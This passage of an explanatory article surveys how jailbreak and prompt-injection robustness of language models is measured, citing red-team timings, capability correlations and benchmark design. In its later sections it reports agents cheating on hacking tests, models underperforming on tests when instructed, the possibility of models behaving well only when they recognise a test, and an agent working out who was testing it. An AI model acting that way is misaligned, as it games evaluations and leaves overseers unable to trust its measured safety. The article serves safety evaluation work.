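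Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less effective once models overtake them. They assumed a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on the exam. Their formula gives a success rate of 64% against a model that scores 80%, 11% against one that scores 95%, and 2% against one that scores 98%. For models that score near 100%, a few ambiguous exam questions could change the forecast several-fold.

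The team acknowledges that an exam score also poorly describes a human attacker who can spend days on one model and reuse whatever works. Even among model attackers, scores on the social-science parts of the exam tracked attack success better than those on the natural sciences and mathematics, perhaps because persuasion matters. Better attack methods also shifted the curve, so a forecast based on 2025 attacks may underestimate the success of later ones.

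### The UK institute's figures

Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute test systems for hours at a time. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tried. The time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, but that comparison covers only two systems, released six months apart and both tested on biological misuse. Testers broke the first with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes partly reflects what other people had already discovered. The second required a new attack. The institute named neither system, so readers can't tell whether one company improved or two companies differed.

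Davies, who leads the red team, called the time needed to break a model a "pretty rough metric" and gave other examples in which it varied for reasons unrelated to release dates. One model took about five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A forecast for next year's models would have to specify the provider and the kind of harm to be much use.

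The institute also compared robustness with capability, using attacks from a public competition that it ran with Gray Swan. It measured capability by scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The $R^2$ was 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards. Greater capability can even help an attacker, for example if the model can decode text that a weaker filter can't.

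Panfilov and colleagues reported an $R^2$ of 0.83 for their own curve relating a target's capability to its vulnerability, after excluding the four early Llama models. They also gave every target the same cautious standing instructions, which removed some of the differences between real products. Their attackers were models with at most 25 tries per request, whereas the institute's attackers were people. Capability may therefore protect well against a limited automated attacker but poorly against a determined person. Both groups agree that heavy investment in safeguards can matter more than capability. Newer versions of a product don't always resist attacks better than older ones. Franco found Fable 5.1 easier to jailbreak than Fable 5, and FAR.AI found that Grok 4.5 had improved on its predecessor only in biology.

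The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the earlier seven-hour result, because hacking and biology often have different protections. The team's tools had probably improved too, since the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks in February. The institute's blog listed no second trends report up to late October 2026, so the comparison with capability has not been updated.

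### When a weak model looks safe

Many attacks disguise a request, and a model has to understand the disguise before it can give harmful help. If $u$ is the share of attacks that a model can follow, and $c$ is the share of those that get a harmful response, then

$$\text{attack success rate} = u \times c$$

In a hypothetical example, an older model can decode 20% of a set of encoded attacks and complies with half of those, which gives a score of 10%. Its successor can decode 95% and complies with 20% of those, which gives a score of 19%. The successor's score is nearly twice as high even though it refuses a larger share of the attacks it can decode. The higher score correctly indicates that more attackers would get help, but it doesn't mean that the refusal training got worse.

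Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, show how much models can vary in understanding jailbroken prompts. The Anthropic team put science questions inside 28 jailbreaks and checked whether five Claude models still answered correctly. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its usual accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used encodings, and in a sample of transcripts the team found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the model had decoded the question.

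More capable models therefore follow more attacks and also give attackers better answers. The institute's automated method reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's filters on the three Claude models that have them. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. Their evidence covers one company's models and mostly multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent, jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average, so they may still reduce performance more on longer tasks.

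### Three large models with negative gaps

Three of the models MLCommons tested, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, did better under attack than on plain requests, which gave them negative Resilience Gaps. Maple and colleagues can't tell whether the models failed to follow the attacks, recognised and refused them, or gave responses that the judge misread.

A failure to follow the attacks seems the least likely main cause, because it should affect weak models most and all three models were among the larger ones. With only eight models, though, this is weak evidence. Chance could explain a very small negative gap, because each model received only 264 plain requests. At an unsafe rate of 10%, that sample size alone gives a standard error of about 1.8 points.

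Whatever the cause, a negative gap doesn't show that a model resists jailbreaks in general. FAR.AI's researchers broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro on every request with an old public jailbreak, although they used different requests and a different interface.

Maple and colleagues suggest that developers may train models to refuse anything that looks like a known jailbreak, even when the request inside is harmless. They may test for this separately in future. A tester could do so by putting harmless requests into the same attack formats as the harmful ones. The numbers in this table are invented, with 100 requests of each kind:

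| Harmless requests in the attack format | Harmful requests in the attack format | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 garbled or irrelevant responses | 90 garbled or irrelevant responses | The model can't follow the format |
| 90 refusals | 95 refusals | The model refuses the format itself |
| 95 correct answers | 95 refusals | The model recognises the harm despite the disguise |
| 95 correct answers | 95 responses that the judge passes but people find harmful | The judge can't read the responses |

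Refusing prompts in a known attack format may have little effect on ordinary users, who rarely write that way, but recognising that a request is harmful is more likely to protect against new formats.

### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it could behave well only during the test, and its score would then overstate its robustness in use. Benchmarks contain plenty of clues, such as hundreds of short, unrelated harmful requests with no sign of a real user. Recognising an attack format doesn't cause this problem, because the model will refuse that format from real attackers too.

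There is little direct evidence on jailbreak benchmarks. The institute's December 2025 report cites research showing that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. It also says that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when instructed to, but that the institute had not detected any doing so without instruction. None of these findings shows that a model changed its refusals because it recognised a safety test.

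In April 2026, the institute described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in one of its isolated test environments. Despite precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of the operators, and reconstructed part of the history of the research there. This result shows that an agent can find out who is testing it, but not that it will then behave more safely. In July, the institute reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. Those tests measure capability rather than robustness, but a prompt injection test would need similar precautions if the agent could inspect its surroundings.

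Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing each harmful request twice, once in the usual benchmark style and once as part of a realistic conversation or task, and applying the same attack to both. If the model complies more often with the realistic version, it may have recognised the benchmark version as a test. But the added context could also make the request seem more innocent, so people would need to check that both versions are equally harmful. Providers could make a better comparison by checking a sample of real misuse attempts, which outsiders can't see.

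### Uses that present benchmarks leave out

Models now read email, browse the web and run software, which gives attackers more ways to attack and more targets. A May 2026 audit sorted attacks from 932 security studies into a table of four kinds of target and six kinds of technique. Three of the best-known benchmarks, HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent (which tests prompt injection against agents that use tools), covered different parts of the table and together filled at most 6 of its 24 cells.

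Some categories of threat, including attacks that disrupt a service, had no standard test. Some published attacks in these categories had made a model process 46 times as much text as normal, and others had succeeded 96% of the time. The audit also found up to 29 names for the same attack, which makes it easy to overestimate how many different attacks a benchmark contains.

The 25% counts every cell equally, however common or harmful the attacks in it are, so it doesn't measure the share of real-world risk that the benchmarks cover. About a fifth of the 507 attack types in the underlying classification came from reasoning about possible threats rather than published attacks. A jailbreak benchmark also doesn't need to test for service disruption. But a buyer who wants to use a model as an agent shouldn't treat a good HarmBench score as evidence about the uncovered threats.

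Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covers only single text prompts. It excludes images, tools and conversations of several turns, even though attackers often do much better when they can revise their attempts. Maple and colleagues point to WASP, a prompt injection benchmark for web agents that separately scores whether the attack diverts the agent from its user's task and whether the agent then completes what the attacker wanted.

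Measuring how often agents are diverted separately from how often they complete the attacker's task will matter more as agents improve. In a hypothetical example, an attack diverts an agent 60% of the time, but the agent completes the attacker's task in only 10% of those cases, so the full attack succeeds 6% of the time. A better agent might be diverted only 30% of the time but complete the task in 90% of those cases, so the full attack would succeed 27% of the time. A benchmark that recorded only diversions would show a 50% drop, even though the rate of successful attacks had more than quadrupled.

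### What to keep and what to rebuild

The parts of a benchmark don't all go out of date at the same speed. For a new generation of models, a benchmark builder could treat them as follows:

| Part | What to keep | What to change or check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Those that still break current rules | Add new kinds of harm and tasks for agents |
| Plain and harmless versions | The paired design | Add harmless requests in each attack format |
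| Fixed attack texts | All of them, as regression tests | Don't use them as the main measure of robustness |
| Attack classes | The underlying mechanisms | Write new versions, including some that older models could not follow |
| Attacker model | The old one, for comparison | Add one about as capable as the new targets, or more so |
| Judge | The scoring rules and saved responses | Measure its errors again on the new models' responses |
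| Test environment for agents | The attacker's goals | Rebuild the tools and remove clues that reveal the test |

Checklists for judging responses to harmful requests, such as the one FAR.AI uses, may need updating as models improve. If a checklist was written when models could give only basic help, a much more dangerous response could get the same score as a basic one. Experts would have to extend the checklist and then rescore saved responses from the older models, so that the stricter standard applied to both generations.

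Smaller models are still useful for finding software errors, comparing attack methods and discarding prompts that never work. But a benchmark builder who uses them to save money should keep some of the attacks that the smaller models fail to follow and try those on the new model too.
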